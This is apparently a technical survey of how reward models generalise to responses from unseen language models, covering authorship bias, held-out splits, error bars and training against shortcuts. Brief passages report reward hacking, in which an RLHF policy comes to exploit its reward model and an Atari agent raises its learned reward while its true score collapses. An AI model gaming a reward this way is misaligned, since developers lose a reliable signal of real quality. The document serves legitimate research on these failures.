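Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested how well a classifier can identify which language model wrote a text. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained the classifier on 10,000 responses from each. On 1,000 further responses per model, it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

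The researchers then altered the responses and retrained the classifier on each altered version:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full response | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text masked | 73.1% |
| Paraphrase by another language model | 91.4% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% |
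| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Word choice reveals much about which model wrote a response. A linear classifier that used only single words and two-word phrases reached 85.5% accuracy. The words "certainly" and "such as" were typical of GPT-4o, while "according to" and "based on" were typical of Claude. Telling models to be brief or to avoid formatting makes them only slightly harder to identify. On four smaller models, a 100-word limit lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%, and a request for plain text lowered it to 91.4%.

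Models from one family are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier identified the right one 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It could hardly distinguish responses that a single model produced with different sampling settings.

These classifiers learned from labels identifying the source, whereas a reward model learns only from preferences. The results therefore show that the cue is available, but not that reward models use it.

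### Scoring the author instead of the answer

A reward model can learn from preference labels to score responses by which model wrote them, even if the labels don't identify the models. If response model A usually beats response model B in the training pairs, the reward model learns to give a bonus to the words and formatting that A uses more often, as it does for any feature that is more common in chosen responses. When A's answer is wrong and B's is right, the difference in content has to outweigh that bonus for B's answer to score higher. A third model that writes like A would receive much of the same bonus, even if its answers were poor.

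Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, looked for such bonuses by comparing reward scores with Chatbot Arena ratings. These are Elo ratings, in which the difference between two models' ratings gives an expected win rate:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − model's rating) / 400))

The researchers had five reward models score many response models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval questions, and averaged the scores for each response model. Response models with higher Arena ratings generally had higher average scores. But some scored far higher than their ratings would predict, notably Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B further trained on preference pairs. It sometimes outscored response models with much higher ratings. The response models with unexpectedly high scores had all had this kind of training.

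To measure the error for a pair of response models, Zhu and colleagues defined a mismatch degree:

mismatch = |P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P)

P is the expected win rate from the Arena ratings, and P̂ is the average win probability that the reward model's scores imply. Suppose a response model is rated 100 points below its opponent, so that P = 0.36. If the reward scores give it an average win probability of 0.77, the mismatch is 0.41 / 0.64 = 0.64. Skywork's Llama 3.1 8B reward model had about this much mismatch when the SimPO model was compared with GPT-4o-mini.

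The measure depends on the spread of a reward model's scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but raises a win probability of 0.73 to 0.88. Differences in mismatch between reward models may therefore partly reflect differences in scale. Arena ratings are also an imperfect standard, since PRISM's participants ranked response models differently from Arena's visitors.

The researchers then tried to correct the bias. They had the SimPO model and GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 prompts, and shifted all of the SimPO model's scores by one constant so that its average win probability matched the Arena ratings. They relabelled the pairs with the shifted scores and trained each reward model on the new labels. As a control, they also trained it on the same pairs with labels from the unshifted scores. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, where the hard comparisons are those in which the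 incorrect response has the more elaborate style:

| Reward model | Mismatch | Average, original | Average, control | Average, corrected | Hard, control | Hard, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 69.9% | 70.0% | 71.5% | 47.6% | 49.3% |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 67.7% | 67.6% | 68.5% | 45.8% | 45.4% |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 64.7% | 65.2% | 65.2% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| GRM | 0.508 | 67.9% | 68.4% | 69.0% | 49.8% | 48.3% |
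| BTRM | 0.162 | 66.3% | 65.8% | 66.0% | 35.3% | 34.8% |

The correction raised average accuracy by about 0.6 points compared with the control. Skywork gained most, mainly on chat, where its accuracy rose from 68.9% to 73.9%. On the hard comparisons, four of the five models were less accurate with the correction than with the control. For those four, the hard comparisons don't support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the correction makes reward models less sensitive to style.

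The relabelled data suggest why. Emoji appeared 2.4 times as often in chosen responses as in rejected ones before the correction, but only 0.6 times as often after it. The correction shifts all of one author's scores by the same amount, whether the answers are good or bad, so the new labels may replace a bonus for that author's style with a penalty.

The correction also reduced mismatch for Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Mistral Large, two response models that were not used in it. However, the reward models' original training data may have included responses from either, so this does not test how they handle unseen response models.

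### Four test sets

A developer can choose test pairs according to whether the reward model has trained on responses from the models that wrote them. Four kinds of test set are useful:

| Source of the two responses | What the test isolates | What else can affect accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two different unseen models | judgement without a learned ranking of these authors | resemblance to models in the training data |
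| One seen and one unseen model | a bonus or penalty for familiar authors | how far the two models differ in quality |
| The same model | judgement without authorship as a cue | smaller differences in quality |
| Models released after data collection | how well the reward model copes with newer responses | changes in quality, and descent from older models |

Pairs of responses from two unseen models most closely resemble the ordinary benchmark task, because the responses still differ in both style and quality. The reward model cannot use a learned association that one of these two models usually beats the other. It can still do well or badly by chance if an unseen model writes like one in the training data.

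For pairs of one seen and one unseen model, comparing how often the reward model and people choose the seen model's response reveals the bonus for familiarity. Accuracy alone does not. Suppose people choose the unseen model's response in 100 of 200 pairs. The reward model agrees with them on 55 of these and on 85 of the other 100, so its accuracy is 70%. But it chooses the seen model's response in 85 + 45 = 130 pairs, or 65% of the time, while people choose it 50% of the time.

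When the same model wrote both responses, authorship can't favour either one. Best-of-N sampling and RLHF usually involve comparisons of this kind. But testing on such pairs also removes the real difference in quality between a strong model and a weak one. Two answers from a strong model may both be correct, so people may choose between them by taste or almost at random. Even a reward model with no shortcuts would then score lower on these pairs than on pairs from different models.

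A fairer test compares accuracy on same-model pairs from seen models with accuracy on same-model pairs from unseen models. Authorship can't serve as a cue within these pairs, so lower accuracy on the unseen models would suggest that unfamiliar writing itself disrupts the scores. The two groups must be about equally hard to rank, so a developer using PRISM could compare pairs with similar user margins.

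Release dates are easy to check, and training data collected before a model existed cannot contain its responses. But a new model may be the successor of one in the training data, or have been trained on its output. If newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, their responses will also be harder to rank. Testing on newer models is therefore a good guide to how well a reward model will work as new models are released, but it poorly isolates the effect of responses coming from unfamiliar models.

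### Splitting by model family

1. Group the response models into families by developer and base model. Different sizes of one model belong together. Sun and colleagues' classifier could tell Qwen2.5-14B from Qwen2.5-32B only 63.1% of the time, so holding out one and training on the other would leave most of the style in the training data.
2. Check for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Release notes are the first place to look, and a classifier can help where they are silent.
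3. As with users, assign whole families to training, validation or test before making any pairs.
4. Remove every pair with a response from a held-out family from the training data, even if the other response comes from a training family. The removed pairs can serve as the test set of one seen and one unseen model. Earlier turns of a conversation also need checking, because they may contain a held-out model's text.
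5. Check which language model the reward model itself started from. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour the writing of their own base model, so a base from a held-out family would weaken the test.
6. Repeat the training with different families held out, keeping the number of training pairs equal. Each family is then unseen in one run and seen in others, so the developer can compare accuracy on the same pairs with and without that family in training.

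The check for distillation matters because style passes from one model to another through training text. When Sun and colleagues trained base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same conversations written by ChatGPT, the classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. When they trained two copies of a Qwen base model, one on Llama's responses and the other on Gemma's, the classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

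They find similar models by leaving one out, training the classifier on the rest, and checking which model it attributes the missing model's responses to. When they left out Grok-2, the classifier attributed 82.8% of its responses to ChatGPT. This doesn't prove distillation, since the classifier has to pick one of the models it knows and models can share other training text. Whatever the cause, two models should go on the same side of the split if they write so much alike that a learned bonus for one would carry over to the other.

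Removing mixed pairs is expensive. PRISM has roughly 38,600 first-turn pairs, which mostly compare different response models. If all 21 models appeared equally often, the pairs would divide as follows:

| Models held out | Both in training | One held out | Both held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,000 | 12,500 | 1,100 |
| 7 | 16,700 | 18,000 | 3,900 |
| 10 | 10,100 | 20,200 | 8,300 |

Holding out four models removes about a third of the pairs from training but leaves only 1,100 pairs that compare two unseen models. Later turns can supply same-model pairs for both training and testing, though they contain more responses from popular models because the highest-rated model continues each conversation.

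### Crossing users with response models

A reward model may depend on familiar users, familiar response models or both. To separate these effects, a developer can hold out some of each and report accuracy for every combination. The following figures are invented:

| | Seen response models | Unseen response models |
|---|---|---|
| Seen users | 74% | 66% |
| Unseen users | 72% | 61% |

All four cells use pairs absent from training. Accuracy falls by only two points for new users when the response models are familiar, so a developer who split the data only by user would report 72% and conclude that the reward model generalises well. Accuracy falls by eight points for new response models, even when the users are familiar.

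When both the user and the models that wrote the responses are new, accuracy falls by 13 points, three more than the two separate drops combined. One possible reason is that the reward model can use what it has learned about a user's habits when only the response-writing models are new, but not when the user is new as well.

The extra three points could also be chance. If a developer held out four of PRISM's response models and a fifth of its users, about 220 first-turn pairs would fall in the bottom-right cell. The 95% margin of error on the 61% would be about 6 points either way, and wider once we account for pairs from the same user not being independent. The eight-point drop would be much harder to dismiss as chance, because its margin would be roughly 4 points, with about 2,000 test pairs in the top-left cell and 880 in the top-right.

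### The policy as an unseen response model

In RLHF, the policy changes with every update, so even if its starting version wrote some of the reward model's training responses, the later versions did not. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) notes, for example, that responses tend to grow longer during RLHF, which makes them less like those in the preference data.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why more data from the original policy may not help. A reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in the data. Once the policy produces different responses, another approximation would fit better, but training would not find it even with unlimited data from the original policy.

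*D2PO* (2024) measures the decline directly, on tasks with a known true reward. It counts how often a fixed reward model ranks pairs of responses from the current policy the same way the true reward does. On most tasks, accuracy fell as training went on, at some points to about 50%, which is chance level. Both responses in each pair came from the same model, so the reward model could not rank them by authorship. The pairs may also have become harder to rank as the policy changed, but this is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because a reward model updated throughout training did not lose accuracy.

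*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also updates the reward model. Adapting it to the policy's latest responses sped up training, as measured by the true reward. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the usual remedy is to collect new preference labels after some rounds of training. It adds that without labelled validation data from the kinds of response the policy is exploring, developers will struggle to notice when the policy starts to exploit the reward model.

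Holding out a family reproduces only part of this change. The family's responses are unfamiliar to the reward model under test, but nobody has optimised them against it, as RLHF does with the policy's responses. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an experiment with Atari games in which a new agent, trained against a frozen reward model, earned higher and higher scores from it while its actual game score collapsed. Accuracy on a held-out family therefore probably overestimates how accurate the reward model will be in the later stages of RLHF.

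Zhu and colleagues report results for Gemma-2-9b-it before and after preference training with SimPO. With GPT-4o-mini as the opponent, the Skywork reward model had a mismatch of 0.155 for the original version and 0.639 for the SimPO version. The two versions belong to the same family, so a family-level split would not have separated them. If a developer wants to know how a reward model will handle an optimised policy, the test set should include models that have been through similar training.

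### Tests across datasets and wordings

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested reward models on preference datasets they had not trained on. Their main subject is weak-to-strong training, in which a small reward model labels the data for a larger one. For comparison, they also trained the larger models on the original labels. These are the results for an 8B Llama model on three datasets about helpfulness:

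| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

The reward model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 18 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than on its own dataset. But even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reaches only 72.6% there. So about 12 of the 18 points come from training on a different dataset, and the rest come from Anthropic Helpful being harder to predict.

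Across all the datasets and both model families, ordinary weak-to-strong reward models scored 6.4 points lower on unfamiliar datasets than models trained on those datasets. Training on the original labels would still have left a gap of 5.2 points. The proposed remedy, which penalises changes to the model's internal state during training, reduced the part of the gap due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, but most of the gap remained.

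The experiment changes much more than which models wrote the responses. Prompts average 565 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, and chosen responses average 389 and 56 tokens. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, while people labelled the other two datasets. Le and colleagues call this a compound shift and say they cannot separate its causes.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested a narrower change, in wording. They compared two ways of computing a reward from the same language model. Explicit reward models are the kind described so far, with an added layer for the score. An implicit reward model uses the probability that the language model gives to the response:

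reward = β · ln(probability after training / probability under a reference distribution)

The reference is usually the language model before this training, and β is a fixed constant. The researchers trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. They ran a similar comparison with reward models trained on RewardMATH. The figures are averages over six language models:

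| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | new UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | new RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench's maths pairs | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

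Implicit reward models were less accurate than explicit ones when the wording changed, but not when the subject changed. Razin and colleagues attribute this to training, which raises the implicit reward by making the particular words of a chosen response more probable. This can make other words with the same meaning less probable. In a small experiment with handwritten statements of agreement and disagreement, both kinds of model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still chose the right response every time, while the implicit ones did so about 2% of the time.

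Responses from a new model are also worded differently, so implicit reward models may be more vulnerable to a change of response model. But the paraphrase test also gives both responses some of GPT-4.1's style. The test on RewardBench's maths pairs is closer to a change of author, because people wrote the correct solutions in RewardBench and GPT-4 wrote those in RewardMATH. However, the two benchmarks draw on the same problems. Unless the researchers removed the overlap, the explicit models may have learned some of the answers in training.

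None of these studies holds out a whole family of response models while keeping the users, prompts and labelling method the same. PRISM records the user and the model for every response, so researchers could run such a test without collecting new preferences. Holding out seven of its 21 models would leave about 3,900 first-turn pairs between unseen models, enough to detect a drop of a few points.

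## What a drop on held-out data shows

Suppose a reward model ranks 72% of new pairs correctly when they come from groups in its training data, and 64% when they come from a group its developer held out. The model may have relied on a shortcut that fails in the new group. But the new group's pairs may also be harder to rank, its members may disagree more, or the difference may be due to chance. The developer needs several more measurements to tell these explanations apart.

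### How far the test prompts are from the training prompts

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, give a simple measure of how well a training set covers a benchmark's prompts. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction. For each of the n test prompts b, the developer finds the most similar training prompt d, then averages these highest similarities:

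similarity = (1/n) · Σ_b max_d cos(b, d)

Here is an invented case with two test prompts and three training prompts:

| | Training prompt 1 | Training prompt 2 | Training prompt 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompt A | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| Test prompt B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The score is (0.91 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.73. The average doesn't show that the training data cover A well and B poorly, so developers should look at the individual values too. Ong and colleagues also use embeddings to look for contamination, and discard test examples that match a training example at a threshold of 0.95. Unlike a search for shared n-grams, this can catch a paraphrase.

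Ong and colleagues built routers, which read a prompt and decide whether to send it to a strong, expensive language model or a weak, cheap one. They scored each router by how much of the quality gap between the two models it recovered, averaged over different budgets. A router that chooses at random recovers about 0.5. These are the results for one type of router:

| Benchmark | Training data | Similarity | Gap recovered |
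|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench | Chatbot Arena votes | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| MT Bench | votes and GPT-4 judgements | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| MMLU | Chatbot Arena votes | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| MMLU | votes and MMLU validation questions | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K | Chatbot Arena votes | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| GSM8K | votes and GPT-4 judgements | 0.53 | 0.57 |

The two columns of results have a correlation of 0.88 over the six rows. But adding training prompts can never lower the similarity, because each maximum then covers a larger set. A large dataset therefore tends to look closer to any benchmark than a small one. The added data also brought new labels, which may have helped the router as much as the similar prompts did.

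For reward models, the main weakness is that the formula looks only at prompts. If a new user asks the February 1900 question in the same words as someone in the training data, and a new response model answers it, the similarity is 1 even though the user and both responses are unfamiliar. The routers show the same blind spot. Ong and colleagues tested them on MT Bench again after replacing both of the models they choose between, without any retraining:

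| Type of router | GPT-4 and Mixtral | Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B and 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The prompts and training data are the same in all nine cases, so the similarity is always 0.65. The formula cannot show that the models changed, or that the change hurt one type of router more than another.

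Developers therefore need a separate measure for the responses. They can train a classifier to tell training responses from test responses on the same prompts. Accuracy near 50% means that this classifier can barely distinguish the two sets. Recruitment records are a better guide than text to differences between users. None of these measures shows whether a difference matters, since a reward model may perform well on a distant test set and fail on a close one.

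### Separating shift from difficulty

A reference model is a reward model trained on data from the held-out group. It shows how hard that group is for a model that has had the chance to learn from it. Suppose the reference model scores 66% on the group's test pairs. The eight-point drop then splits in two:

drop = (familiar groups − reference) + (reference − held-out group) = (72 − 66) + (66 − 64) = 6 + 2

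Even a model trained on this group scores six points below 72%, so those six points count as the group's difficulty. The other two count as shift, the drop from not having trained on the group. Le and colleagues' cross-dataset tests allow the same comparison.

The reference model must have the same base model, training settings and number of training pairs as the original, and none of the users in its training data can appear in the test. The number of pairs is the hardest to match, because developers usually hold out a small group. If the reference model had only 2,000 training pairs and the original had 40,000, its 66% may be too low. With more data it might reach 69%, and the split would become three points of difficulty and five of shift. A developer can check whether more data would help by training the reference model on a quarter, a half and all of its data. If accuracy is still rising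 when all the data is used, the estimate of shift is probably too small.

Part of a drop attributed to difficulty can also come from a shortcut. The invented reward model from earlier would rank 71% of pairs correctly from content alone, but it reaches 82% where a shortcut favours the chosen response in 80% of pairs. In a held-out group where the shortcut favours each response equally often, it scores 62.5%. A reference model trained on that group would learn no bonus for the feature and could score 71%. The calculation would then attribute 11 points of the 19.5-point drop to difficulty, even though content is equally easy to judge in both groups. Those 11 points are the accuracy that the shortcut added in the first group. Only the remaining 8.5 points, lost because the shortcut misleads the model in the held-out group, would count as shift.

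Testing the reference model on the familiar groups helps expose this. In the shortcut example, it would score 71% there too, which shows that the familiar pairs are no easier. In the case with the eight-point drop, a score of 72% would mean that the held-out group is harder. A score of 66% would mean that the original model gained its six points from something it learned about the familiar groups. That could be a shortcut or real knowledge of their preferences, and an edit test is a better way to tell which.

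### The ceiling set by disagreement

A reward model gives each response a single score, so disagreement among people limits its accuracy. The highest accuracy it can reach on a test set is the share of people who agree with the majority, averaged over the comparisons in the set.

Estimating the ceiling takes more than one label per pair. Suppose two randomly chosen people from the group judge every pair, and they agree 66% of the time. Very different patterns of disagreement would produce that figure:

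| How people divide | Two people agree | Ceiling on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 78% to 22% on every pair | 66% | 78% |
| 90% to 10% on half the pairs, evenly on the rest | 66% | 70% |
| unanimously on 32% of pairs, evenly on the rest | 66% | 66% |

For an agreement rate A, the ceiling lies between A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. To narrow that range, a developer needs several labels per pair, at least for a sample of the pairs. PRISM's participants rated only their own conversations, so the developer would have to recruit more people to judge the same responses.

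A lower ceiling can explain why a group is difficult. Suppose the ceiling is 76% for the familiar groups and 70% for the held-out group. The original model is then four points below the ceiling on familiar data, and the reference model is four points below it on the held-out group. Greater disagreement in the held-out group would account for all six points of difficulty, and a better reward model could score at most four points above the reference model's 66%. Lambert and colleagues estimate ceilings of 60 to 70% for some older preference test sets, which suggests that such low ceilings are realistic.

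Asking some people to judge the same pair again a few weeks later would separate two sources of disagreement. If they often contradict themselves, the labels are noisy, and adapting the model to each user will not help much. If they are consistent but differ from one another, a personalised model could be more accurate than any model that gives everyone the same score.

### Error bars when users supply many pairs

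The usual margin of error assumes that the pairs are independent. With 2,000 pairs and 65% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 2,000), or 1.07 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±2.1 points. But if 50 users supplied 40 pairs each, accuracy will vary from user to user, so the 2,000 pairs contain less information than the formula assumes.

The design effect corrects for this. For m pairs per user and a within-user correlation ρ, it is

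design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

A correlation of 0.05 means that 5% of the variation in the results lies between users and the rest within them. With 40 pairs per user, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95. The interval widens by the square root of that number, to about ±3.6 points. The same correlation gives very different intervals for other test sets:

| Users | Pairs per user | Design effect | Equivalent independent pairs | 95% interval |
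|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 2.95 | 678 | ±3.6 |
| 50 | 400 | 20.95 | 955 | ±3.0 |
| 500 | 4 | 1.15 | 1,739 | ±2.2 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | ±2.1 |

As in Barreto and colleagues' formula, adding users narrows the interval far more than adding pairs from the same users. The interval is wider when users supply unequal numbers of pairs. A bootstrap handles that case without a formula. The developer draws users at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs from each user drawn, recalculates the accuracy, and repeats the process a few thousand times.

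If the familiar and held-out test sets in the invented case each have 2,000 pairs from 50 users, the eight-point drop has an interval of about ±4.9 points after the correction, so it is unlikely to be chance. The estimate of the two-point shift has less noise because the original and reference models judge the same pairs, and only pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If there are 400 such pairs, the interval for the shift is ±2.0 points before the correction and ±3.4 after it, assuming the same design effect, so the shift could easily be zero.

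Pairs also cluster by response model. A test on four held-out response models may have thousands of pairs, but it samples only four writing styles, so a confidence interval computed over pairs doesn't show how well the reward model would do on a fifth. Reporting results for each response model separately at least shows how much they differ. Training adds variation too, since the same recipe with a different random seed gives a slightly different reward model.

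### Choosing a model on the held-out set

A held-out group stops being a fair test once a developer uses it to make choices. Suppose a team trains 20 equally good versions of a reward model, tests them on the 2,000 pairs from 50 users, and keeps the one that scores highest. If the versions' errors were independent, that score would be about 3.4 points too high on average. But the versions tend to get the same pairs wrong, so the excess is smaller. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, it would be about 1.5 points, still most of the two-point shift.

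The remedy is to hold out more than one set of groups, using one to choose settings and another to test the final model once. A second set also helps reveal whether a result depends on the dataset. ArmoRM, the reward model that labelled the Magpie pairs in Skywork's data, scores attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity separately before combining the scores. A 2026 analysis found that these attribute scores look valid on some datasets but not on another, so a developer who checked only the favourable datasets could have wrongly trusted the scores elsewhere.

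### What training against shortcuts shows

Changing the training provides a different kind of evidence. If a method removes only a shortcut, accuracy should rise on data where the shortcut fails. On new pairs from the training source, where the shortcut still works, accuracy should stay level or fall. Researchers need both scores because, if both rise, the method has probably improved the reward model more generally, such as by reducing overfitting.

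Three recent methods raised scores on outside benchmarks:

| Method and base model | Benchmark | Ordinary training | Trained against shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaCF, Qwen3-4B | RewardBench | 83.2% | 85.5% |
| DynaCF, Qwen3-4B | RewardBench 2 | 63.5% | 66.1% |
| DynaCF, Qwen3-8B | RewardBench | 86.9% | 87.5% |
| DynaCF, Qwen3-8B | RewardBench 2 | 67.9% | 68.0% |
| Causal decomposition, Gemma 2 2B | RewardBench | 72.5% | 74.5% |
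| Causal decomposition, Gemma 2 9B | RewardBench | 83.2% | 86.8% |
| Kernel method, Llama 3 8B | RewardBench | 84.7% | 87.8% |

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, reduce the influence of training pairs that the reward model seems to rank by surface features. Before training, fixed rules produce altered versions of each chosen response, for example by stripping Markdown, cutting repetition or toning down confident phrases. During training, the current reward model scores these versions against the unchanged rejected response. The pair's sensitivity s is the average change in the score gap, plus a penalty for each version that loses to the rejected response. The pair's loss is then multiplied by

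weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

so a pair whose ranking depends heavily on presentation counts for as little as a tenth of a stable one.

The results on RM-Bench, which crosses style with correctness, are the most informative:

| Comparison | 4B, ordinary | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, ordinary | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: correct response has the more elaborate style | 91.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
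| Normal: same style | 74.4% | 78.2% | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| Hard: incorrect response has the more elaborate style | 41.3% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 54.4% |

The gap between the easy and hard comparisons shrank from 50 to 41 points for the smaller model, so it relies less on style. Accuracy on the easy comparisons didn't fall, as it would have if this were the only change. Accuracy rose on comparisons where both responses have the same style and a preference for elaborate text can't help. The method therefore seems to have improved the model's judgement of content as well.

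One of the paper's controls suggests that an arbitrary reweighting would not have worked. When Liu and colleagues calculated the sensitivities only once, before training, the 4B model's RM-Bench average fell from 69.0% to 66.4%. Recalculating them throughout training raised the average to 73.1%. The benefit therefore depends on finding the pairs that the current model gets right for superficial reasons.

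The researchers trained on HelpSteer3 but report no accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, so the effect on in-distribution accuracy is unknown. They also report no repeated runs. They varied several settings, only on the 4B model, and the values they used gave the best scores on the benchmarks in the main results. They attribute the 8B model's smaller gains to its being less prone to shortcuts, but selecting settings on the 4B model may also have contributed to the difference.

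Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to make the reward model pay more attention to the prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's embedding from the response. The reconstruction error e is low when the response reflects what the prompt asked for, and it enters the loss with a weight k:

loss = −ln sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected + k · (e_chosen − e_rejected))

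The added term is negative when the chosen response fits the prompt better, so the reward model has to separate the scores further to reach the same loss, and the training signal is weaker when the rejected response fits better. The decoder gave the original response a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. It distinguished chosen from rejected responses no better than chance, so the error carries little information about preference.

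RewardBench's subsets show where the 9B model's gain came from. Converting the percentages back into pairs gives these changes:

| RewardBench section | Ordinary training | Causal decomposition | Change in correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.4% | 94.7% | −6 |
| Chat Hard | 63.4% | 68.9% | +25 |
| Safety | 89.7% | 88.2% | −11 |
| Reasoning | 82.9% | 89.9% | +100 |

The pattern is partly what we would expect from a model that has lost a shortcut. Accuracy rose on Chat Hard and fell slightly on Chat, where most pairs compare a strong model's response with a weak model's, though six pairs are too few to establish a fall. Lu and colleagues explain the loss on Safety by noting that the decoder can treat a refusal as off-topic, because a refusal doesn't do what the prompt asked.

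Outside benchmarks can have shortcuts of their own, and one could account for some of the net gain here, nearly all of which came from Reasoning. Correct solutions in PRM Math tend to be shorter, so a model can become more accurate there by losing a preference for length. The training did weaken that preference. In a test on rewritten responses, the ordinary model apparently scored the longer version higher about three quarters of the time, and the new model did so close to half the time.

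*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) addresses several shortcuts at once. Its method, PRISM, is unrelated to the dataset of the same name. It measures features of each response such as length, variety of vocabulary and sycophancy, using GPT-4o to rate sycophancy. The loss requires a wider score gap when the two responses have similar features, because the model then has to find the difference in the content. A second term penalises any correlation between the features and the scores within a batch. GPT-4o also rates helpfulness, which is an odd feature to include because a reward model should give higher scores to helpful responses.

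The paper's table lists a RewardBench score of 83.6% for the ordinary Llama 3 8B model, but the model's four section scores average 84.7%, so the improvement is 3.1 points rather than 4.2. Accuracy on Chat fell from 99.4% to 98.7%, while the other three sections rose.

Ye and colleagues compare their model on RM-Bench with other developers' reward models, which had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. They report that their model's scores have almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Yet it scored 90.6% on the easy comparisons and 46.9% on the hard ones, so it still relies heavily on style. The styles in RM-Bench differ in Markdown formatting, which is not among the features the paper lists, and this may be why the reliance remains.

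Neither Ye and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues include an in-distribution score in their main results. Both took their training pairs from the RLHFlow collection, which seems to be largely the same data as the Preference 700K set. Skywork's team found matches for 800 RewardBench prompts in that set. The benchmark scores may therefore be less out-of-distribution than they appear, but the overlap affects the ordinary and modified models alike, so it does not explain the gains.

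All three papers show higher accuracy on outside benchmarks, but not whether accuracy on the training source rose or fell. DynaCF's results on RM-Bench are the best evidence that a model came to rely less on a shortcut, because they separate the pairs where style helps from those where it hurts.

### Whether benchmark scores predict usefulness

Developers care about accuracy on held-out data mainly because they expect it to predict how well a reward model will work in practice. Preference Proxy Evaluations, a 2024 benchmark by Frick and colleagues, was an early attempt to check this. It tested reward models on human votes and on questions with checkable answers, then compared the results with the quality of policies trained with those reward models through RLHF.

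Malik and colleagues made a similar check for RewardBench 2. For best-of-N sampling, they sampled 16 responses from one policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, to each prompt in seven standard evaluations covering maths, code, instruction following and general knowledge. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring response to each prompt. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average evaluation results of the selected responses.

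Since one policy wrote all 16 candidates, this is good evidence that RewardBench 2 measures more than whether a reward model can recognise which model wrote a response. Factuality had the highest correlation of the six domains, and the maths domain predicted results on maths and coding tasks especially well. Focus and Ties were less predictive, partly because none of the seven evaluations tests those skills directly.

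The figure is less useful for choosing between two good reward models, because the 113 models range from poor to excellent and a wide range raises a correlation. If the same relationship held among models whose scores were only a third as spread out, the correlation would be about 0.5.

The benchmark predicted the results of RLHF much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model, reached 60.3. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 all brought the policy to about the same level as direct training.

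One reason may be that the researchers report the best checkpoint from each run. If a policy improved at first and later began to exploit its reward model, the decline would not show. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy also limits how much errors in any reward model can harm the policy. Longer training with a weaker penalty might reveal differences that did not appear in these runs.

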